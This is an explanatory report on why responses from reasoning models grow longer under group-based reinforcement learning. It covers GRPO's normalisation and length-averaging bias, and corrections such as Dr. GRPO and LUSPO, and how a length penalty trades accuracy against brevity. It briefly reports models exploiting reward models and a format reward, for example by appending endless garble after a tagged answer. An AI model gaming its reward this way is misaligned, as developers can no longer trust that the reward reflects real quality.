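# Length inflation in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, and the difficulty of rewarding accuracy and brevity with one number

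## How group-based reinforcement learning scores a response

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers get this behaviour mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and a training algorithm makes the better ones more likely. The responses tend to grow longer as training goes on. Sometimes accuracy improves too, but when it stays the same or falls while the responses keep growing, researchers call this length inflation.

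Most attempts to stop length inflation modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a similar algorithm. Whether they work depends on fairly small details of how GRPO uses a response's score to update the model.

### Tokens, and rewards that a program can check

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Models first learn to do this by predicting the next token across trillions of tokens of text. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that this stage reinforces every token equally, so the resulting model cannot distinguish preferred outputs from poor ones. Later stages, including reinforcement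 learning, have to teach it that distinction.

A response is everything the model writes for one prompt, including its reasoning and final answer. Its length is measured in tokens, most of which are usually reasoning. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it told the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another, and placed no other constraint on what the model wrote.

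The score a response receives is called the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method, it comes from a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Mathematics and programming allow a simpler method because a program can check the result. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". A verification function returns a fixed amount, usually 1, if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For a maths problem, the function compares the final answer with the known one, and for a programming problem, it runs the code against a set of tests. *DeepSeek-R1* added an equally weighted reward for using the tags correctly. Its developers did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

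*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that checkable rewards exist only where someone can verify the output objectively, and that even there they capture a narrow notion of quality. For example, a correct answer earns 1 whether it took 500 tokens or 20,000. The checker is sometimes another language model. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes the training of a trillion-parameter model, a second model took over as judge once the problems became hard enough to have answers in several valid forms.

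### One GRPO step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) had introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. Training a language model with PPO normally requires an extra network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that the algorithm can tell a good result from an ordinary one. GRPO replaces the critic's estimate with the average reward of several responses sampled from the same prompt. Removing the critic also saves a good deal of memory, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) note in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*.

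A training step begins with a prompt $q$. The current model writes a group of $G$ responses to it, $o_1$ to $o_G$. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, and *DeepSeek-R1* used groups of 16. Bay and Yearick (2026) give 8 or 16 as the convention in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

Next, each response receives a scalar reward $r_i$, a single number for the whole response. A developer who wants to reward correctness, formatting and brevity has to combine all three into that number.

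The algorithm then converts rewards into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards in the group spread around their mean. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation is normalisation. A response that scored above its group's average has a positive advantage, and training will make it more likely. A negative advantage has the opposite effect. The comparison never leaves the group, so the same reward of 1 can be worth a lot on a hard question and very little on an easy one.

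Last comes the change to the model. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to increase this objective, here in the form that *DeepSeekMath* gives for it:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right]$$

$$J_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}$$

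- $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J_i$ for what response $i$ contributes to the objective, and $\mathbb{E}$ for an average over prompts and the groups sampled for them.
- $o_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of response $i$, $o_{i,<t}$ is everything before it in that response, and $L_i$ is the response's length in tokens.
- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of that token under the model as it now stands, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ its probability under the model that wrote the group. Their ratio, $\rho_{i,t}$, starts at 1.
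- $\varepsilon$ sets how far the ratio can move before clipping takes effect.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and $\beta$ is the weight on that drift.

Dividing by $L_i$ is called length averaging, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identified it as a source of bias towards longer responses. Not all papers use "GRPO" for the same objective. The objective in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by $L_i$ and uses one ratio for the whole response.

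Clipping lets developers make several updates from one batch of responses with less risk of wrecking the model. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it, the response has a positive advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the value Schulman and colleagues suggest. Training pushes the probability up. At 0.60 the ratio reaches 1.2, and further increases no longer improve the objective. With a negative advantage, the downward push stops at 0.40. The "min" covers tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way. If a token in a good response has dropped to 0.35, the unclipped term is smaller, so raising the probability still improves the objective.

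In the original tests, on seven simulated robotics tasks, PPO averaged 0.82 with this setting and −0.39 with no restraint, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further but does not bound the ratio itself. Language-model developers also use clipping in very different ways. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so the ratio was still 1 and clipping had no effect, while the first training stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used an $\varepsilon$ of 10, which clips a rising ratio only above 11.

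The advantage $A_i$ does not depend on the token position $t$, so every token in a response gets the same advantage. This matters for response length because if a correct response contains two false starts and a page of needless re-checking, they get the same positive advantage as the line that solved the problem.

### Six responses, three of them right

In a group of six responses with correctness rewards [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0], the mean reward is 0.5. Each reward differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1 for the three correct responses and −1 for the three wrong ones.

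That calculation uses the population standard deviation, which averages the squared distances over all $G$ responses. The sample standard deviation divides by $G-1$ instead. In this example it is about 0.55, which shrinks the advantages to about ±0.91. Papers differ in which version they use, and often don't specify it. *DeepSeekMath* writes only "std". Bay and Yearick use the population version, as does *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), but the standard-deviation function in PyTorch, a software library common in this field, divides by $G-1$ by default. The choice matters little, because the sample version multiplies every advantage by $\sqrt{(G-1)/G}$, which is 0.91 for a group of six and 0.97 for sixteen, and never changes a sign or an ordering. This report uses the population version from here on.

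When a group has unequal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, the rarer kind gets advantages that are larger in magnitude. If only one of the six responses is correct, it gets about +2.24 and each of the five wrong ones about −0.45. A rare success is therefore strongly reinforced, although the update as a whole is weaker than for an even split. Setting aside clipping and the drift term, Bay and Yearick proved that with right-or-wrong rewards the update from one prompt equals the contrast between its correct and incorrect responses multiplied by the group's standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of the $G$ responses are correct. The multiplier is 0.5 for three out of six and 0.37 for one out of six.

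When every response in a group is correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect on the model. The same is true when every response is wrong. A question that the model gets right 90% of the time produces an all-correct group of eight about 43% of the time. Bay and Yearick calculated from recorded solve rates that, across the 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, 44% of groups of eight would be all-correct or all-wrong. These groups have no effect only as long as the reward depends on correctness alone.

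### Length that buys accuracy and length that does not

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, define length inflation as a tendency towards unnecessarily long responses that make the model more expensive to run without a proportional gain in quality. In this literature, the term usually refers to responses growing longer during training without a proportional gain in accuracy or quality. The definition sets no threshold, so applying it takes some judgement. Models write one token after another, so each extra token takes computing time and makes the user wait longer. Longer responses also slow training, because each GRPO step begins with the model writing groups of responses.

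Shrivastava, Awadallah and colleagues (2025), in *Sample More to Think Less*, studied a clear case. They started from Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, and looked at what 100 steps of GRPO on maths problems did to it. Response length during training went from about 4,000 tokens to 14,000, even though the reward already marked down long correct answers. On five benchmarks, the change from before to after was:

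| Benchmark | Average tokens | Change in length | Accuracy (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 10,900 → 14,800 | +36% | 64.2 → 72.4 | +8.2 |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 10,100 → 13,300 | +32% | 72.2 → 77.7 | +5.5 |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | 9,600 → 12,700 | +32% | 84.7 → 86.0 | +1.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 6,600 → 10,700 | +62% | 67.0 → 67.5 | +0.5 |
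| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10,300 → 13,900 | +35% | 57.7 → 56.7 | −1.0 |

Responses got about a third longer or more on every benchmark, whether or not accuracy improved. On AIME, a hard American school competition, eight points is a worthwhile gain for a third more tokens. The science and programming results are clearly length inflation. The training set contained no programming problems, so the extra length in programming responses carried over from other subjects and brought no benefit.

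Hard questions lead to both longer responses and more mistakes, so Shrivastava and colleagues compared responses to the same question. On 72% of the AIME 2025 questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, longer responses were more likely to be wrong. This doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model may keep writing after its reasoning has gone wrong, but it is evidence against the idea that longer reasoning is generally better.

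There is also strong evidence that longer responses can be useful. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by GRPO without any human-written examples of reasoning, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 while its responses grew steadily longer. Its reward had no term for length. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens late in training, accuracy and length both jumped. Calling that growth inflation would be odd, though the curves don't show how many of the added tokens the model needed.

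*Ring-Zero* measures more directly how much extra tokens improve accuracy. The final trillion-parameter model has three modes, trained under different length limits. The low mode averages 2,353 tokens per response and scores 68.8% on AIME 2026. The medium mode averages 8,085 tokens and scores 90.8%. The high mode averages 20,817 tokens and scores 91.4%, so roughly 12,700 more tokens add only 0.6 of a point. On the February 2026 round of HMMT, a harder competition, moving from medium to high adds 4.3 points. Whether extra length is wasted therefore depends on the question, and an ideal model would adjust its length accordingly. Plain reinforcement learning did not produce such a model. Responses kept growing even on easy questions that the model already answered correctly at the first attempt, which *Ring-Zero* calls "length inertia". In a smaller model, raising the limit from 16,000 to 32,000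 tokens nearly doubled the average response length but increased reward only marginally.

Models that learn from human preferences also drift towards long answers, but for a different reason. According to Li and colleagues, reward models are biased towards verbose text, and training exploits this bias. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) measured response length on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests. The base model averaged 668 tokens. Training with a reward model on chat prompts raised the average to 729, while training with a verifier lowered it to between 434 and 440. On maths problems, every version stayed fairly close to the base model's length, so verifiable rewards evidently do not inflate responses in every setting.

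Developers can address the preference problem in the training data. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek built 66,000 training comparisons in which the preferred and rejected responses had similar lengths overall, so that length would be a poor clue to quality. Li and colleagues point out that this kind of fix has no counterpart under verifiable rewards, where responses are scored by checking them against the right answer and there is no learned preference to correct.

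## Why responses grow when nothing rewards length

Responses grow during training even when the reward depends only on correctness. Much of the research attributes this growth to length averaging, the division by response length in GRPO's objective, which a developer can remove by changing one line of code. But responses also get longer on problems that the model already solves every time. All responses to such a problem earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the averaging method has no direct effect on them.

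### What length averaging does to right and wrong answers

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argued against length averaging in March 2025. Every token of a response has the same advantage $A_i$, so dividing by the response's length $L_i$ has the same effect on the update as giving each token an advantage of $A_i/L_i$.

Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1. If one has 1,000 tokens, each token gets −1/1,000. If the other has 4,000, each token gets −1/4,000, so training discourages its tokens only a quarter as strongly. If both answers were right, with an advantage of +1, tokens in the short answer would get four times as much encouragement as tokens in the long one. GRPO therefore favours short answers among right ones and long answers among wrong ones.

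Whether responses get longer on average depends on how these pressures add up, and a rough formula helps here. Suppose one small training step changes the log-probability of each response in proportion to a weight $w_i$. The model's average response length on that prompt then changes in proportion to

$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i\,(L_i-\bar L)$$

where $\bar L$ is the mean length in the group. Length averaging makes $w_i=A_i/L_i$, and a positive $S$ means growth. The formula treats responses as if the model could adjust each one separately. A real model can't, so $S$ gives a direction at best.

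For example, a batch might contain four responses of 1,000 tokens and four of 4,000, with an advantage of +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one. If three of each length are wrong, $S$ is +2.25 and responses grow. If three of each length are right, $S$ is −2.25 and they shrink. If two of each length are right, $S$ is zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) likewise states that low accuracy during training leads to longer responses and high accuracy to shorter ones.

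GRPO's advantages complicate this because they always sum to zero within a group. With two right answers out of eight, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If right and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, one right answer offsets three wrong ones at each length, and $S$ is zero again. Under the same condition, this holds for any other split. Liu and colleagues make a similar point when they call the effect of the bias in GRPO "not very significant".

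In practice, right and wrong answers differ a good deal in length. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* reports that a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3,518 tokens for right answers and 11,519 for wrong ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Problem difficulty accounts for some of that gap, but the calculation still uses unequal lengths, whatever the reason.

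Suppose a group has two right answers of 4,000 tokens each, one wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and one wrong answer of 16,000. Each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. Under length averaging, $S$ is about +3.5, so responses grow, because each token of the short wrong answer is penalized 16 times as much as each token of the long one. Without the division by length, tokens in both wrong answers are penalized equally, and $S$ is negative. The bias can therefore increase length even in a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, if some of the wrong answers are very long.

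GRPO did not introduce the division by response length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* checked five open-source implementations of PPO and found it in all of them, although PPO's published formula has no such term. The paper suggests that programmers may have carried the habit over from pretraining, where every text fills a window of fixed length and dividing by that length is harmless. Two of the five codebases belong to SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, well-known attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both projects had this bias in their code when they reported growing responses, which had seemed to be independent evidence that long reasoning emerges from reinforcement learning.

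### The Dr. GRPO correction

The paper's remedy is Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It starts from the quantity that training is supposed to increase, the expected reward. The gradient of that quantity, the direction in which to move the model's parameters, is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}\left[(r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{L}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,\,o_{<t})\right]$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, any number that does not depend on the response. The formula sums over tokens because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. The derivation does not divide by $L$ or by a standard deviation. The group's mean reward can serve as $b$, which introduces a constant scaling factor.

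Dr. GRPO therefore replaces the division by $L_i$ with division by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed in a response. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, which had given extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

To compare the two algorithms, the researchers used each to train the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model on questions from the MATH dataset, rewarding only correct final answers. At first, reward and response length rose together in both versions, as they had in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, the Dr. GRPO model gave substantially shorter wrong answers, as the argument predicts, without a loss of accuracy.

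A second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B after extra pretraining on mathematical text. With GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which people tend to read as a model learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO reached similar accuracy with much less growth in length. The paper also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, already wrote things like "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning, and that self-reflection in R1-Zero's responses did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

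These experiments show that the corrected algorithm restrains length, but not which of the two corrections is responsible, because they were tested together. The lengths appear only as training curves for two fairly small models, without a table of token counts, so it is hard to say how much of the growth the bias had caused. Some growth remained under Dr. GRPO and needs another explanation.

### When the same bias makes responses shorter

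Liu and colleagues think the bias matters much more in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 relative of GRPO. Its designers wanted steadier training for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. GSPO replaces the separate probability ratios for each token with one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/L_i}$$

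The exponent keeps long responses from producing extreme ratios. It also brings back length averaging, because differentiating $s_i$ gives a factor of $1/L_i$.

Clipping then upsets the balance between right and wrong answers. When a response's ratio leaves the permitted range, GSPO drops all its tokens from the update, so it discards far more tokens than GRPO does. Developers also tend to set a wider limit for rising ratios than for falling ones, a technique called clip-higher. In these experiments the limits were 0.0025 above 1 and 0.002 below it. Training pushes down the ratios of wrong answers, so they drop out sooner than right answers. The right answers that remain dominate the update, and length averaging favours the short ones among them.

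Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that also accepts images, on a set of visual reasoning questions, changing only the loss (the objective with its sign reversed) between runs. Responses grew under GRPO and kept shrinking under GSPO. When the researchers mixed in a harder set of maths problems, responses grew under GSPO too, so the training data can evidently outweigh the bias in the loss.

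Their correction, Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization (LUSPO), multiplies each response's term by its length, which cancels the $1/L_i$. On two text models it had this effect:

| Model | Average tokens, GSPO → LUSPO | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 2,611 → 3,940 | 11.8 → 14.7 | 11.2 → 13.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 6,757 → 11,014 | 76.7 → 83.6 | 59.2 → 76.3 |

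Removing length averaging made responses longer here but shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiments. Dividing by length can lengthen or shorten responses, depending on whether right or wrong answers dominate the update. The extra tokens also came with large accuracy gains on the bigger model, so it would be a mistake to call this growth length inflation.

*Ring-Zero* provides some independent support. It compared four algorithms on a 104-billion-parameter model, and responses grew very little under GSPO. The evidence that the bias is small in GRPO is weaker. Liu and colleagues argue for it from the balance of right and wrong answers, but their experiment compares GRPO with GSPO, which also differ in their ratios and clipping.

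### Three ways to average, and two opposite complaints

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a widely used variant of GRPO from 2025, has a third rule. It adds up the terms for all tokens, from all responses together, and divides by the total number of tokens. This is token-level averaging. Leaving aside the factor $1/G$ and the differences in how each algorithm computes $A_i$, the rules compare like this:

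| Averaging rule | Weight on each token | Total weight on the response | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the response's own length (GRPO) | $A_i/L_i$ | $A_i$ | Short right answers over long ones, long wrong answers over short ones |
| Divide by a constant $C$ (Dr. GRPO) | $A_i/C$ | $A_iL_i/C$ | Whichever lengths go with right answers |
| Divide by the total tokens, $N$ (DAPO) | $A_i/N$ | $A_iL_i/N$ | The same as a constant, except that tokens count for less when $N$ is large |

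Dr. GRPO and DAPO use nearly identical rules. DAPO divides by $N$, the total number of tokens in the batch. $N$ is the same for every response in that batch, so it acts as a constant, like the fixed divisor in Dr. GRPO. Yet researchers credit Dr. GRPO with stopping length growth and blame DAPO's token-level averaging for causing it.

Verma (2026), in the practitioner's handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, points out that under token-level averaging a long response has more influence on the update because it has more tokens, so a long right answer gets more total reinforcement than a short one. If responses lengthen while accuracy stays flat, Verma advises averaging within each response first, which is GRPO's original rule. The chapter wrongly says that Dr. GRPO was built to remove the bias of token-level averaging; Dr. GRPO was built to remove the bias of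 averaging within each response. The chapter also says that token-level averaging spreads the penalty for long wrong answers thinly, but averaging within each response does that. It reports no measurements.

The advice itself has experimental support, though. In its first training stage, *Ring-Zero* summed the terms for all tokens without dividing by response length, to make a base model that gave short responses write more. It then compared token-level averaging with averaging within each response on the 104-billion-parameter model. Token-level averaging made responses much longer, while averaging within each response kept their length flat. *Ring-Zero* used within-response averaging in the later stages to control length.

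Dr. GRPO and the first stage of *Ring-Zero* therefore weight tokens in essentially the same way, and one paper reports that this restrains growth while the other reports that it drives growth. The formula for $S$ suggests how both could be right. Without length averaging, and with GRPO's usual advantages, it becomes

$$S\propto\sqrt{k(G-k)}\,\left(\bar L_{\text{right}}-\bar L_{\text{wrong}}\right)$$

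where $k$ is the number of right answers and the two $\bar L$ terms are the average lengths of right and wrong answers. Responses drift towards whatever length the right answers have. If a base model writes a few lines and only its longer attempts solve the problem, responses grow. If the failures are long and rambling, responses shrink.

This is a conjecture, and testing it would require the lengths of right and wrong answers from both sets of runs. The experiments also differ in model size, clipping, and whether they penalise drift from a reference model. But the conjecture clears up a common confusion about the word "unbiased". Dr. GRPO's update is unbiased because, on average, it points in the direction that raises expected reward, which can easily involve longer responses.

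### Wrong answers as the driver

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* puts wrong answers at the centre of its explanation, and much of its mathematics concerns PPO. In PPO, the reward arrives at the last token and the algorithm passes it backwards, shrinking it by a factor $\lambda$ at each step. A common choice for $\lambda$ is 0.95. Over a long response the shares add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, or 20, times the final reward, however many tokens there are. The usual code then divides by the number of tokens $T$, which gives

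$$\text{loss}\approx-\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

where $R$ is the final reward minus what the critic expected. Suppose a wrong answer earns −0.5 and the critic expected 0. The loss is 0.01 for a 1,000-token response and 0.0025 for a 4,000-token one. Training lowers the loss, and a failed response has a lower loss when it is longer. With a positive $R$, short responses do better.

The $T$ in that formula comes from length averaging, so the argument largely restates the bias that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found in PPO code. The researchers who made the argument see more of a disagreement. They object that looking at the divisor alone is misleading, because the sum over a response's tokens also grows as the response gets longer. That is true of the response's total weight, as the table above shows, but the case for Dr. GRPO depends on the weight of each token, which does fall. Both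 sides also predict that under GRPO, negative advantages lengthen responses and positive ones shorten them.

To test the PPO account, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response earned −0.5. Responses grew and the loss fell. With this constant reward, the formula makes the loss fall whenever responses lengthen, whatever the cause, so the correlation is weaker evidence that minimising the loss drives length than the researchers take it to be. The growth itself is more telling, because it happened even though no response, long or short, earned a positive reward.

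With GRPO, by contrast, responses to the same kind of problem collapsed to fewer than 80 tokens. Every response in each group was wrong, so every advantage was zero and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained. Under GRPO, wrong answers can affect response length only when some of the other responses in their group are right.

For those mixed groups, the paper has a separate argument that does not depend on averaging. Every completed response ends with a stop token, which makes the software stop generating text. If the response has a negative advantage, the update makes that token less likely at that point, so the model is more likely to keep writing. The paper calls a negative advantage a "sufficient condition" for encouraging longer responses, but this is too strong, because the same update also lowers the probability of all the tokens before the stop token, and the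 model may take a different, shorter route next time. Training also makes the stop tokens in the group's correct responses more likely.

In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) better isolated the contribution of wrong answers. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B in three ways on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The first method was GRPO. The second was supervised training on the model's own responses, which raised the probability of right ones and lowered that of wrong ones. The third was supervised training on only the right responses.

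Response length stayed roughly constant when the model was trained only on right answers. When training also included wrong answers, by either method, the average length of wrong responses fell at first and then rose substantially, while right responses grew only slightly. This fits the account in which training discourages long failures too weakly. However, the model trained only on right answers scored lower on Countdown, at 53.6%, compared with 65.9% for the version trained on both right and wrong answers and 71.4% for GRPO.

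In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (2025), Mu, Zeng and colleagues provide less direct evidence for the same conclusion. They trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models by GRPO using only the right answers or only the wrong ones, then tested each with the response limit cut from 32,768 tokens to 8,192. On AIME 2024, the tighter limit lowered the larger model's score by 3.9 points after training on wrong answers and by 1.3 points after training on right ones. The smaller model lost 5.3 and 3.8 points respectively. Presumably more of the responses ran past 8,192 tokens after training on wrong answers. The models trained on wrong answers also generalised better to other subjects, which is another reason for developers to keep wrong answers in the training data.

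If wrong answers lengthen responses, training on problems the model can solve at least some of the time should shorten them, and in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* it did. The researchers built three sets of four AIME 2024 problems, which the model solved on average 38%, 25% and 16% of the time. Accuracy rose as responses got shorter on all three sets, under both PPO and GRPO. In a longer PPO run on only eight MATH problems, average length across four benchmarks fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, but only because of a gain on multiple-choice science questions; accuracy fell by one to three points on the three maths benchmarks.

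### Growth on problems the model already solves

None of this explains why responses lengthen on easy problems. When every response in a group is correct, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that group. The same is true when every response is wrong, and groups of either kind are common. Mu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets, and only 46.9% of the problems in one and 27.1% in the other produced both right and wrong answers.

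In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's response length on problems it had solved in every attempt at the start of training. They trained the model by GRPO, with length averaging and without a penalty for drift. Responses to these problems kept getting longer, on test problems as well as training problems, so the model was not just memorising particular solutions. Responses also grew under supervised training from the same base model, even though supervised training has no advantage term.

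Their explanation is that one model has to handle both easy and hard problems. On hard ones, it helps to hesitate, check a result or try something else, and the model often begins these steps with words such as "wait" and "however". Training on hard problems makes the model more likely to write such words on all problems. Once a "wait" appears in the solution to an easy problem, more reasoning usually follows, even if the problem is already solved. The formula for $S$ leaves out this spillover because it treats each prompt's responses as separate from everything else the model does.

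The evidence is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. During GRPO training, the model used more words such as "wait" both on problems it always solved and on those it solved less than 60% of the time, and the increase was larger on the harder problems. Responses also grew longer, but a longer response tends to contain more of any common word, so the counts can't show whether the extra uses of "wait" caused the extra length. The supervised run also has a simpler possible explanation, since a model that learns from long examples may just copy their length.

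Better evidence comes from Dynamic Outlier Truncation, a remedy that Wu and colleagues tried. It acts only on groups in which every response is correct, and cuts off any response that is far longer than the others. The cut response loses its final answer and so its reward, which gives it a negative advantage. This affected about 0.5% of responses, yet on AIME 2024, which is hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average length fell from 15,498 tokens to 5,151 and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 52.2%. If a penalty on easy problems can change behaviour on hard ones, it is quite plausible that training on hard problems lengthens answers to easy ones. However, the training run also capped every response at 8,000 tokens, so truncating outliers can't account for the whole drop in length.

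The length inertia in *Ring-Zero* is the same kind of growth, but the paper attributes it to token-level averaging, which gives long responses more credit early in training and so teaches the model that writing more is a safe way to earn reward. That may well have contributed to the growth in *Ring-Zero*, but it can't be the general cause, because Wu and colleagues saw responses to solved problems lengthen under GRPO's own averaging.

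In *Ring-Zero*, responses were nearly twice as long with a 32,000-token limit as with a 16,000-token limit. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model blindly fills whatever space it has, but some of the increase may be growth that the lower limit had been holding back. A response that hits the limit has no final answer and gets no reward, so the 16,000-token limit harshly penalizes anything longer. Raising the limit to 32,000 removes that penalty for responses between the two limits.

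### What a corrected loss can and cannot fix

Dividing by a constant instead of $L_i$ fixes the weak penalties for long failures, including the version of the problem in PPO code. LUSPO's correction removes the pressure towards short answers in GSPO. Dividing by a constant does not stop responses from growing when longer attempts really do succeed more often, and most developers wouldn't want it to.

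The correction also doesn't remove the needless parts of a successful response, because every token still gets the same advantage. *Ring-Zero* reports an extreme case. One version of its format reward required only that the model put its reasoning inside a pair of tags. Responses grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and the developers found endless garble after the answer. By then the response had already met the format requirement, so nothing that followed could lower the reward. The developers fixed this by also requiring the response to put its answer in tags and stop immediately after the closing tag.

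Spillover from hard problems to easy ones also remains, because it does not depend on how the loss weights tokens. Once responses to easy problems have grown longer, rewarding only correctness creates no pressure to shorten them. That pressure has to come from a reward, or another part of the training procedure, that depends on length.

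## What one reward number can say about accuracy and length

A developer who wants shorter responses usually subtracts something for length from the reward. In the plainest version, a response of length $L$ earns

$$r=c-\lambda L$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the length weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward each token costs. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, object that a constant $\lambda$ imposes a "global and linear trade-off" on easy and hard problems alike. It does, but that is less of a problem than it sounds. Most of the trouble starts when GRPO normalises the reward, because after that $\lambda$ no longer sets the price of a token.

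### One price for easy and hard questions

Suppose a model can answer each of two questions either briefly or at length:

| Question | Tokens | Chance of a right answer | Expected reward at λ = 0.01 per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, brief | 500 | 98% | 0.975 |
| Easy, long | 4,000 | 99% | 0.950 |
| Hard, brief | 2,000 | 10% | 0.080 |
| Hard, long | 12,000 | 40% | 0.280 |

On the easy question, 3,500 extra tokens add one percentage point of accuracy, or about 0.003 of reward per 1,000 tokens. On the hard question, 10,000 extra tokens add thirty percentage points, or 0.03 per 1,000. With any length penalty $\lambda$ between those two values, the brief answer earns more reward on the easy question and the long answer earns more on the hard one, so the same penalty can produce very different lengths.

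A fixed $\lambda$ suits a developer who must limit the total number of tokens used across all questions. Suppose a model maximises a score equal to its expected number of right answers minus $\lambda$ times its expected number of tokens. No other behaviour can get more answers right on average without using more tokens, because it would then have a higher score.

A fixed $\lambda$ doesn't suit a developer who refuses to lose any accuracy. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, accuracy on the easy question drops from 99% to 98%. Preventing that takes a $\lambda$ below about 0.003, and a question that gains one point from 20,000 extra tokens would need a $\lambda$ below 0.0005. $\lambda$ has to be low enough for the training question that gains the least accuracy per extra token, and the developer doesn't know that gain in advance. Some methods adjust $\lambda$ during training so that the developer doesn't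 have to guess.

### When a weighted sum can reach the whole Pareto front

Correctness minus $\lambda$ times length is a weighted sum, and an old complaint about weighted sums is that they miss parts of the Pareto front. The front is the set of outcomes in which accuracy cannot rise without more tokens and tokens cannot fall without a loss of accuracy. With one easy and one hard question, the model has four options:

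| Easy question | Hard question | Total tokens | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | Brief | 2,500 | 1.08 |
| Long | Brief | 6,000 | 1.09 |
| Brief | Long | 12,500 | 1.38 |
| Long | Long | 16,000 | 1.39 |

Each option that uses more tokens also gets more answers right, so all four are on the Pareto front. But no value of $\lambda$ gives the 6,000-token option the highest weighted sum.

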